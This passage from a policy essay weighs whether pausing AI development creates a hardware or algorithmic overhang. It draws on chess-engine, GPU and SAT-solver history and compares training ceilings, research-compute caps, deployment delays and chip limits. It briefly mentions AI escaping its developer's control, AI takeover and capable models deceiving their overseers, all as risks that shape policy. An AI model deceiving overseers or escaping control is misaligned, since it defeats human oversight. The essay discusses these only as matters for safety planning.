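This is a good answer to the claim that the treaty caused the surge. The treaty had lapsed five years before the United States entered the war, and the timing of the surge fits the war much better. But the commenter who proposed the example thought that countries would probably abandon an AI pause because of a war, and then develop AI as fast as they could. In that case the surge in spending would come on top of whatever chips had accumulated, and the acceleration would still be a concern even if the spending, and not the pause, had caused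 most of it.

### Graphics chips and the advances of 2012

AI has already had a surplus of computing power that built up for other reasons. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, went without suitable hardware for decades. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), most of the specialised AI computers built in the 1980s and early 1990s suited a rival approach based on logic. Chips made for video games eventually worked, because drawing a scene and training a network require the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the huge and competitive games market with driving down the price of these chips, which could make training 50 or more times as fast.

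An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much graphics cards could improve the results of an old method. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes a plain neural network trained with backpropagation, a technique that was already decades old. The graphics card ran it about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so training the best network took almost five days instead of the six months or so an ordinary processor would have needed. That network misread only 0.35% of the digits, compared with 0.39% for the best of the more complicated methods and 0.70% for a plain network from 2003. The faster hardware also made it practical to create a nearly endless supply of training examples by distorting the images.

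The larger advance came in 2012 with AlexNet, which three researchers at the University of Toronto trained on two gaming cards. It got 16.4% of the images wrong in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, while every team in the contest's first two years had got at least 25% wrong. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that AlexNet's design differed little from that of 1990s image-recognition networks. But it had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with 60,000 in a well-known network from 1998.

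The hardware had been available for some time. In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Few people were interested, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009. Once researchers saw what the chips could do, they switched to them quickly. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

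AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's advance equalled three to six years of earlier progress, depending on how error is measured. That is well short of a ten-year jump, and the estimate is very uncertain because the ImageNet contest had run only twice before. As with optical fibre, the advance needed several developments, not only hardware. The ImageNet dataset, with 14 million labelled images, had been ready only since 2009, and its creators calculated that building it with student labour would have taken 18 years. *Learning to Play* (2026) also credits better algorithms, and perhaps free, high-quality software.

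This is still probably the best precedent for an overhang in AI, because the same hardware had been on sale for years and produced a sharp improvement once people used it well. But it had gone underused because most researchers had lost interest in neural networks, not because a rule stopped them. It is hard to imagine AI chips sitting idle for that reason today.

### Old programs on new machines

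Chess makes it possible to separate better hardware from better software, because old programs still run and ratings measure strength fairly precisely. Players' ratings use the Elo scale, on which

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

so a player with a lead of 200 points should score about 76%. Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed running old and new programs on both old and new hardware. If new programs are better only on new machines, then much of what looks like progress in software is really adaptation to faster hardware.

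Hippke had already done part of this in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on LessWrong. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that a modern program, Stockfish 8, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. In his 2021 revision, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he measured the speed of old machines more directly and moved the date to 1997. PCs running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006.

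Home computers were therefore powerful enough to match the world champion about nine years before anyone had written the software. Despite this large hardware overhang, the ratings of the best PC programs rose fairly steadily throughout, with no sudden jump, because programmers found the missing improvements a few at a time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace that found the same pattern in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small steps. Grace warned that these were probably favourable cases, since people tend to measure progress where there is a lot of it.

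Hippke also found that extra hardware helps less and less. When he cut the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine per move by a factor of 64, from 17.5 million to about 273,000, its rating fell by 272 points. Another 64-fold cut cost it 1,127 points. A company that came out of a pause with 64 times the compute could likewise gain a lot or rather little, depending on how far returns had already diminished. (The comparison is loose, because Hippke varied the compute for playing chess, not for training a model.)

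The other half of the test puts an old program on a new machine. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor had become about 8 times as fast in that time, but the old program needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. With 8 times as much, it gained 189 rating points, which was half of the gap between the programs on one rating list and 30% of the larger gap in Stockfish's own tests.

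He later tried Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. On modern hardware it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. Hippke calculated that about 200 times as much compute had raised its rating by only 274 points, out of the 1,215 that computer chess had gained since 1994. Hardware mattered more in an older comparison of two versions of the program Crafty, which VandeWettering (2014) reports in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*

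| Programs compared | Period | Share of the gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Crafty | 1995–2010 | about two thirds |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 30–50% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 1994–2020 | 23% |

The shares differ partly because they depend on the standard of play. One participant in the discussion of these tests calculated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending far more than a thousandfold. But a 1995 program can hardly reach the 2015 standard on any machine, so software seems much more important at that level.

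Newer software beat faster hardware in a direct chess contest. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran a new program on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program, on a PC about 50 times as fast. The phone won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, but a program that depended mainly on speed should have lost badly.

Historical trends alone can make compute look more important than it was. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in compute explained 88% of the variation in their strength, with each tenfold increase corresponding to a gain of 242 points. But software improved over the same period, so a simple comparison attributes some of the gains from better programming to hardware. Any estimate of compute's importance based on AI's past growth has the same problem.

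A test outside chess suggests that hardware and software also make each other more valuable. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran three old programs and three new ones on computers from 1999 and 2019, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each. These are the average numbers of problems solved:

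| | Old programs (1996–2003) | New programs (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 53 | 94 |
| Computer from 2019 | 80 | 191 |

The new computer alone solved 27 more problems and the new programs alone solved 41 more, but together they solved 138 more. Whichever improvement came second would have appeared to account for most of the gain. If the same is true of AI, algorithms found after chips have accumulated would have larger effects than if researchers had found them earlier. Fichte and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for other problems or programs.

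### Who pays for the hardware

A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that Heninger had looked at the wrong technologies. Most of them advance through research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which the reader expected to keep getting cheaper even during a pause in frontier AI.

Land speed records and AlexNet partly support this objection, since progress in both cases was sharp once people used an input that had advanced elsewhere. But in both cases someone else had paid for that input. Air forces and airlines paid for jet engines, and record-breaking cars made no difference to the jet engine market. Gamers paid for graphics chips, and would have bought just as many if neural network research had stopped in 2005.

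AI companies now pay for most of the progress in their own chips, so a pause could slow that progress, whereas the wartime halt to record-breaking could not have slowed the development of jet engines. Makers of phones and other computers would still pay for better chip factories, but they would have much less reason to pay for the specialised designs, fast memory and large data centres that AI needs.

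## How the effect depends on what is paused

If a pause let AI companies keep buying chips, it would do little to slow the chip industry, and developers would have much more unused capacity when it ended than if chip production had also stopped. Most measures proposed in 2026 fall between these two cases, and many of their supporters do not want to stop AI development at all.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer by helping to build its own successors. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI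 to build better AI.

The possible measures differ in what they allow to grow and in what a company could suddenly use when they end.

| Measure | What keeps growing | What a company could use at once afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training runs | Chips, experiments, AI help with research | Chips for a much larger run, and ideas that need one |
| Cap on research's share of compute | Chips, and research compute along with them | Chips that were serving customers |
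| Waiting period before new models help with research | Nearly everything, with slightly older AI doing the research | Models it has already trained |
| Limit on chip production | Algorithms, data, AI help with research | Little, since factories take years to expand |
| Halt to all of these | General improvements in computer chips | Little at first |

### A ceiling on training runs

A ceiling on the compute a company may use to train a single model still lets chips accumulate and researchers test ideas at smaller sizes. Under the plan in Irving (2026), *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a company that pauses by itself could stop only its frontier training runs or stop small-scale capabilities research too. Stopping only the largest runs leaves the most potential for a jump in progress when the pause ends, because nothing else has to slow down.

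Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest runs for two years. Without the freeze, runs would have grown fourfold a year, so when it ends companies have the chips for a run 16 times as large as the ceiling allowed. Algorithms would normally have improved threefold a year, but with compute held fixed, Patel and Han measured an improvement of only about 1.57-fold a year. If the difference comes from ideas that help only in larger runs, those ideas add another factor of (3 ÷ 1.57)^2 = 3.7 when the freeze ends. The combined jump is about 58-fold (16 × 3.7). This is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or about 20 months of progress at the old rate.

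During the freeze, progress would run at about a fifth of its normal rate. If companies then took a year to use what had accumulated, the earlier recovery formula gives progress about 2.6 times as fast as normal for that year. This assumes they would catch up completely, which is more than we should expect from developers who had done no larger runs during the freeze. Still, of the five measures, this one fits the overhang argument best.

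A rising ceiling creates a much smaller problem than a fixed one. If the ceiling doubled every year while the chip supply would have supported fourfold annual growth, after two years companies would have enough chips for a run 4 times as large as the ceiling, instead of 16 times.

A ceiling would probably also slow AI less today than it would have in 2023. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and AI systems now help researchers improve models without a larger run. If AI labour can easily replace compute, a ceiling would do little to prevent abrupt progress even while it was in force.

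### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has recently tried a much narrower measure than a ceiling. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model (the initial training on text and other data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

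Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The estimated delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its researchers could keep running experiments, and the company could use the chips it had reserved for pretraining for something else. A run that starts in January can also use better methods and more chips than one that started in November. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute rises by about a third in six weeks, so the delayed model should be better than it would have been if training had started on time.

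The delay deprives Anthropic of six weeks of help from the next model. Losing two or three days out of 42 corresponds to that help making research 5% to 8% faster over those weeks. This is only a way to make sense of the forecast, which comes from a fuller model of AI progress. If the next model would have made research 50% faster, the same delay would have set Anthropic back two weeks.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One wondered whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay might barely slow it down. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would slow progress by more than the pretraining delay alone. Either way, six weeks is too short for much unused capacity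 to build up.

### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. This includes training, experiments, generating and filtering data, any AI agents that help with these, and work that improves both capabilities and safety. Because experiments count toward the limit, a company could not run more of them to make up for smaller training runs, as it could under a ceiling on training run size. But its total supply of chips would keep growing, and its research compute would grow with it.

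They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Arithmetic gives a similar answer. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap cuts its research compute by a factor of about 4.3 (64 ÷ 15). If total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, research compute returns to its starting level after about twelve and a half months.

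The delay takes time to build up. Suppose that reaching each milestone takes a fixed total amount of research compute. A milestone due t years after the cap begins then moves to a new date:

4^(new date) = 1 + 4.3 × (4^t − 1)

A milestone due after six months comes about eight months late, and one due after a year comes about eleven months late. For later milestones, the delay levels off at about a year. If compute grew only threefold a year, it would level off at about sixteen months. The formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the help that better AI gives to research, so its agreement with Larsen and Dean may be partly luck.

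A fixed cap therefore slows progress for a year or so and afterwards mostly keeps it a year behind. To hold research compute constant while total compute grew fourfold a year, governments would have to tighten the cap from 15% to 3.8% after one year and 0.9% after two. Companies could then move far more compute back into research if the cap ended. Raising research's share from 0.9% to 64% would multiply research compute by about 68, equivalent to three years of normal growth.

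*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, giving more compute to safety research delays new capabilities only if the laboratory takes that compute from capabilities research rather than from customers. So a rule that only required more safety research might not slow AI down at all.

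### Lifting the cap

If governments removed a 15% cap overnight, a company could immediately multiply its research compute by 4.3, slightly more than a normal year's growth. The world's stock of chips, which tripled in 2025, would take about a year and four months to grow that much at its 2025 rate.

The size of this jump depends on the cap and hardly at all on how long the cap has lasted. A company that goes from spending 15% of its compute on research to 64% multiplies its research compute by 4.3, whether the cap lasted six months or six years, as long as it still wants to spend 64%. By contrast, a fixed ceiling on training runs leads to a larger jump the longer it lasts, because the gap between the largest permitted run and the largest possible one grows every year.

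How much faster research would go depends on what the company did with the chips and how easily AI labour can replace compute. Tadepalli thinks his analysis of Anthropic favours limits on research compute. In the formula he used, putting all the extra compute into experiments would make research 4.3^0.45 = 1.9 times as fast. If AI already did nearly all the research and the company also ran 4.3 times as many AI researchers, compute and labour would rise together and research would go 4.3 times as fast. The jump is therefore more dangerous later, when AI does most of the research.

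A stricter rule would allow a bigger jump when it ended. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Ending the rule would allow that share to rise from 5% to 64%, an increase of 12.8 times, which equals nearly two years of normal growth.

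Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in steps. Research compute would normally grow about 41% a quarter. The next table shows the effect of raising the permitted share by the same percentage each quarter until the share reaches 64%.

| How the 15% cap ends | Increase from each step | Growth in research compute during the first year |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 327% | 17-fold, mostly on the first day |
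| Four quarterly steps | 44% | 17-fold |
| Eight quarterly steps | 20% | 8.3-fold |
| Sixteen quarterly steps | 9% | 5.7-fold |

With eight steps, the permitted share would go from 15% to 18%, 22%, 26%, 31%, 37%, 45%, 53% and then 64%. Each step adds about half as much as an ordinary quarter's growth (on a logarithmic scale), so nobody would notice a break. For two years, research compute would still grow about twice as much each year as it normally does. Four steps would also avoid a sudden jump, but research compute would grow very fast for a year.

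Companies might also wait for new chips instead of taking chips back from paying customers. If a company kept its other work at the same size and gave every new chip to research, research would take about seven months to go from 15% of its compute back to 64%. By then, its research compute would have grown tenfold, compared with 2.4 times in a normal seven months. A company in a close race might well choose to lose customers rather than wait.

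Larsen and Dean would use the year gained by the cap to agree on a longer-lasting policy, and do not expect to end the cap by letting everyone race again. If that worked, there might be no sudden release. But a one-year cap could also end because the politicians who wanted it had lost an election.

### A waiting period before new models help with research

Amodei's speed limit is a wait between training a model and using it to build the next one. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The wait would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

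Almost nothing stops during the wait. Chips keep arriving and the company can keep training, while its researchers use the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by about four months. Lifland and colleagues estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

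| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

Lifland's figures are medians and are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI takeoff, so the similarity of the results is little evidence that the model is right.

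The delay can be longer than a single wait because companies have to wait again for each new model, but it is much shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues during them. In a simple calculation for Anthropic's experiment, Häggström assumed six more generations of models before AI escapes the company's control, no progress during the waits and no build-up of unused capacity, and got 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because the model researchers already have is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

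Suppose a company's current model makes research 2.5 times as fast as people could manage alone, and the next one would make it 3 times as fast. During a 60-day wait for the new model, the company does as much research as people alone would do in 150 days, instead of 180. With the new model, it can make up the missing 30 days of human work in 10 days, so the wait delays its research by 10 days. If the new model would have made research 5 times as fast, the same wait would delay it by 30 days. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while models improve gradually and more when they improve quickly.

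Ending a waiting period would therefore cause an unusually small jump. If governments suddenly ended a 60-day wait, companies could start using models at most 60 days newer than the ones they had been using. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the newer models would have at most 1.5 times as much of it. The jump would be no larger after several years of the policy unless progress had sped up.

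The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The corresponding factor would be about 6, so ending that rule in one day would be a bigger shock. A capability freeze, which forbids companies from using any model above a fixed level for research, is worse in this respect. The models used for research would stop improving while the newest ones continued to improve, so the gap would grow for as long as the freeze lasted.

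A delay before internal deployment could also pause training or let it continue. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a delay that would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. During that time, the company could use a new version of a model only for safety testing, but could keep training it. The post argues that pausing training would give developers an incentive to submit fewer versions for testing. It also argues that a pause would create an "algorithmic overhang", since researchers would keep finding improvements and could apply them all when training resumed.

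*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but rates a combination above either alone if it is politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period last longer. If both ended on the same day, companies would get more research compute and better AI systems for doing research at the same time, and the two effects would multiply. It would be safer to lift the cap first, in steps, and keep the waiting period until research compute had stabilized.

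Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the longer wait would gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock make this criticism themselves. The 15% cap comes closest, by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

### A limit on chip production

The other measures mostly change what companies do with their chips, while a limit on production reduces the number they will have later. This makes the premise that computing power accumulates while capabilities stand still less likely to hold.

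Even holding production steady would make a large difference. If the world's stock of AI chips triples in a year, that year's production equals two thirds of the stock at the end of it. Suppose factories then keep producing the same amount of computing power every year. The stock grows by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. After two years it is 2.3 times its original size, instead of 9 times. (This ignores chips that owners retire.)

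*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so a doubling time of four months would become eight. The model excludes a software intelligence explosion, so if AI labour can easily replace compute, a limit on chips would slow progress much less than the model predicts.

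A production limit would also take longer to work than a cap. Chips already in data centres would keep running, and companies could still move them from serving customers to research. Research on algorithms would continue too, so ideas that need larger runs could accumulate. But when the limit ended, there would be no stockpile of idle chips on which to try them. Chip factories take years to build or upgrade, so supply could not jump immediately. It could still rise quickly if manufacturers had kept spare factory space ready, much as sales surged when spending rose in 2023.

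The case for including chips in a pause is strongest when the agreement is long. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out in full, the world would keep building chips until 2040. If the agreement collapsed then, an intelligence explosion would be about 600 times as fast as one in 2030, by the estimates given earlier.

Suppose governments instead held annual production at the level that had tripled the stock in the year before the deal. After ten years the stock would be about 7.7 times as large. By the same rule, in which ten times the compute makes an explosion five times as fast, an explosion would then be only about 4 times as fast as in 2030. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about three months, instead of the fraction of a day that the original plan implies. That might still be far too fast, and algorithms that nobody was allowed to use would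 make it faster.

A limit on chips may also be easier to impose than its scale suggests. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) notes that governments have considerable leverage because frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. The essay is still fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, particularly between countries.

A production limit would hurt more people than a research cap. Larsen and Dean's cap would give customers more compute, while a production limit would leave them with less than they would otherwise have and probably raise prices. People who mainly want to slow research might therefore reasonably start with the cap and add a production limit only if they expect the slowdown to last for years, since most of the chips for a one-year slowdown are already on order.

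### A halt to all of these

A complete halt would stop large training runs, capabilities research and the production of AI chips. Companies might keep using existing chips to serve customers, but the stockpile of AI chips would not grow. Factories for phone and computer chips would still improve, and researchers outside AI companies could still publish ideas.

Some opponents think such a halt would be very hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to get better and cheaper, and on rapidly growing investment. In this account, a pause would frighten investors and end that growth, leaving only Moore's law. Progress would probably not rebound, and people might never build superintelligence.

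The argument that a pause would drive investors away nearly contradicts the overhang argument, although both are arguments against pausing. The overhang argument predicts a rush after the pause because chips accumulate during it, but few extra chips would accumulate if investors left. Each argument could be right about a pause of a different length.

If chips got cheaper during a pause but nothing else improved, the jump afterward would be small. At 49% more computing power per dollar each year, the same budget would buy 2.2 times as much compute after two years. That is worth about four months of normal progress, and probably less, because part of the 49% comes from chips designed specifically for AI. Companies would then have to buy the chips, rebuild their teams and relearn how to do large runs.

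How quickly companies could restart would depend on what happened to their staff. In Irving's version of a pause, a company would move researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would resume training if other companies did not stop too. Keeping the researchers makes a pause less harmful to the company and easier to agree to, but it also preserves the skills that would let the company catch up quickly. Keeping data centres running and investors patient has the same effects. A halt that is easy to reverse is more likely to end in a rush than one that does lasting damage to the industry.

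### Slowing gradually or stopping and restarting

Several writers prefer adjustable limits to a complete stop. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that nobody knows exactly when AI will enter the critical period, when extra time is most valuable. A pause that starts too early stops AI progress when safety work can achieve less, and prevents people from learning when the critical period is. If the pause ends before that period, they may have no more time in it than they would have had without a pause, and possibly less.

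In Gan's earlier model, a one-year pause reduced the time spent with nearly dangerous systems. The pause delayed the first milestone by twelve months but the last by only five, so the laboratory went from the first to the last in about 11 months instead of 18. Slowing progress between those milestones would have given more time with such systems than pausing before the first.

The essay suggests limits that rise at an adjustable rate. It mainly proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a separate ceiling on individual training runs as a backstop. A tax is useful because governments can change the rate gradually, and companies that value extra compute most can still buy some. The AI Futures Project would similarly adjust its minimum shares for customers and safety according to measurements of AI capabilities. If progress returned too fast after governments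 loosened the limits, they could wait longer before loosening them again.

A slowdown can also create an overhang. If research compute grows slowly for five years while the supply of chips grows fast, about as much capacity goes unused as in a pause, and removing the limit in a day would release it just as suddenly. A slowdown avoids a jump only if it ends gradually or never ends. Governments could instead stop AI development completely and then let it resume under a rising cap. This might be easier, because a complete stop is simpler to define than the right speed for a slowdown.

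It would be hard to make governments keep to the schedule. Belrose doubted that they would end a pause gradually while rivals were catching up, and they would face the same pressure with a rising cap. A published schedule would also let companies order chips and plan larger runs for the date of each step. But starting with a small increase has an advantage over a single end date, because officials can see what companies do with the first increase before allowing the second.

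Leicht thinks governments will probably try to slow AI in the near future, even if nobody has worked out how to do it. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and limits on how much progress companies may make at a time. He recommends using all three in sequence. If no such plan is ready, he expects politicians to choose something blunt, such as shutting down a laboratory or moving all compute from research to serving customers. The second option would stop research while the chips kept running, with no rule for how research should restart.

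## Whether a delay followed by faster progress is worse than no delay

A pause followed by faster progress can still delay dangerous AI. If developers stop for twelve months and later make up seven of them, dangerous systems arrive five months later than without the pause. Opponents of a pause can reply that the faster progress would shorten the critical period by those seven months. This is the period just before AI could do catastrophic harm, when extra time is most useful.

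### Why later time might be worth more

Hadshar and Lintz gave the fullest version of this reply in a 2023 post, as a charitable reconstruction of Altman's reasoning that neither of them fully accepted. They agree that, in the abstract, it would be safest for AGI to arrive late and then improve slowly. But they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI arrives early, partly because less unused compute will have built up. It could then make sense to accept less time before AGI in return for more time during the takeoff.

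On this view, time during the takeoff is valuable because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing how they will behave. Governments tend to respond to what they can already see, and they need time to draft and pass rules. The public adapts to AI partly by using it. Gradual progress also helps if researchers rely on each generation of models to make the next one safe. GPT-5 might be useful for aligning GPT-6, but much less useful for aligning a system several generations ahead.

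All of this is plausible, but safety researchers would still have models to study during a pause. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models of the time. Today's models can do far more. Studying stronger models also requires someone to build them first. Conjecture objected that developers have no good theory of which capabilities are safe in which model, so every advance made to learn more is a gamble.

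Another part of the 2023 case is weaker now. Hadshar and Lintz thought an early takeoff would make coordination easier because only a handful of companies, all Western, worked at the frontier, but Chinese developers are now only months behind.

One reader of their post pointed out that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, and compared two policies they can choose, hurrying and not hurrying. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, the chance is 25% if companies hurry and 3% if they don't. But this result depends on the 45-point gain in the second world, which the reader simply assumed. If the gain were only half a point, hurrying would be the worse policy.

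### The break-even case

In a comment under Conjecture's post, Christiano estimated the trade-off for research that speeds AI up. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring dangerous systems only about half a year closer, because raising investment, improving chips and training new researchers all take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. The loss and gain would cancel out if later years were twice as valuable.

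A pause reverses the trade. It gains a year before the critical period and loses half a year within it. For a one-year pause, the net gain, measured in years of ordinary time, is

net gain = 1 − (years lost later × value of later time)

The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Later time lost | Later time worth the same | Worth 2× | Worth 5× | Worth 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 |
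| 0.25 years | +0.75 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 years | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 0.75 years | +0.25 | −0.5 | −2.75 | −6.5 |

Christiano also thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average difference was smaller. Someone who valued all the time gained from a pause at a tenth of later time would reject a one-year pause that removed more than about five weeks later on.

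His half-year figure was a guess, but the growth rates used earlier give a similar result. Effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, and 0.60 of that comes from compute. If chips accumulate during a one-year pause while algorithms stand still, developers can later recover about 56% of the lost progress. One of Hadshar and Lintz's readers also estimated a half, by guessing that algorithms matter about as much as better hardware. The agreement isn't very impressive, since both calculations assume that hardware accounts for about half of progress.

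The true figure might also be much lower. A commenter from AI Impacts replied to Christiano with preliminary, unpublished work on past technologies, in which large advances seemed not to affect the rate of later progress. If the absence of an advance also has no effect, developers would resume at the old rate after a pause, and no later time would be lost to faster progress. The commenter warned that the data were limited and the statistics far from rigorous. The data also came from technologies that had kept improving, so they are weak evidence about a complete halt.

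Another assumption in the break-even example, that all the catching up happens during the critical period, favours opponents of a pause. If a pause ended several years before AI became dangerous, developers would use up most of a training overhang while the stakes were still fairly low. The lost half-year would then come before the critical period, and the pause would still have gained a year.

### How much later time a pause can take away

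A pause can't shorten the critical period by more than its original length. RobertM used this point against people who expect rapid progress at the end. If the critical period would last only a couple of years anyway, an overhang shortens it only if developers can use up the overhang much faster than that, in months or perhaps a year, and he doubted that they could. For example, if the critical period would have lasted eighteen months and developers need at least twelve months to use up the overhang, a pause of any length shortens the critical period by at most six months.

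He also thought the overhang argument relies on an indirect effect outweighing an obvious one. If superintelligence would have arrived within two years, a two-year pause certainly delays it. Anyone who thinks the faster progress afterwards matters more needs a good reason. By the same logic, a short pause gains little if superintelligence is decades away.

Gan's earlier model of a laboratory that pauses shows how the loss levels off. These are the results if the 18 months of progress in the model are the critical period:

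| Length of pause | Critical period afterwards | Critical time lost | Pause does net harm if later time is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 6.8 months | 1.8× |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 11.5 months | 2.1× |
| 4 years | 1.9 months | 16.1 months | 3.0× |

The table makes long pauses look safer than they are, because it wrongly treats every month of the critical period as equally valuable. Longer pauses look better by this measure because the time gained keeps growing while the loss can never exceed 18 months. But while cutting the critical period from 18 months to 11 would be unpleasant, cutting it to two would leave hardly enough time to train one model and test it properly, and no time for a government to respond.

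RobertM's argument is also weaker for an inference overhang, which a company could use almost immediately if AI did the research. Under the earlier estimates for Plan A, three years of accumulated chips would shorten an explosion from a year to about two weeks.

The timing of a pause matters even more than its length. If developers pause for a year during the critical period, the time they gain is as valuable as the time they lose to faster progress afterwards. Losing half a year would therefore still leave a net gain of half a year, however much more valuable that period is than earlier time. The break-even objection applies only to a pause that comes too early, and whether 2027 is too early is now one of the main disagreements about pausing.

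### What people can do with early time

Some kinds of work are more useful before the critical period than during it, so for them an extra year beforehand could be worth more than an extra year later. Security is the clearest case, because nobody can take back a model once someone else has copied it. A company that secures its computers a year before it has a dangerous model is much better off than one that finishes a year after. Agreements between countries may be similar, since they take time to negotiate and a country about to win a race has less reason to sign.

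By contrast, studying how very capable models deceive their overseers may be impossible to do well until such models exist. So no single multiple applies to all of the work, and the value of a pause depends on what people do with it. Larsen and Dean think the year their cap would gain is most likely too short by itself to prevent an AI takeover.

A pause also has drawbacks that a calculation in years leaves out. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post argued that some of what people learn from improving AI is also useful for safety, so after a pause they would reach the dangerous level with less total knowledge, even if they had the same amount of time at that level.

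A pause could also change what people build. One of RobertM's critics worried that a ban on large training runs would push researchers towards designs that are harder to instruct and understand than language models. But he thought it might instead lead people to build agents on top of existing language models, which he considered the best chance of alignment. Which is more likely is unclear.

### Pauses that end on conditions

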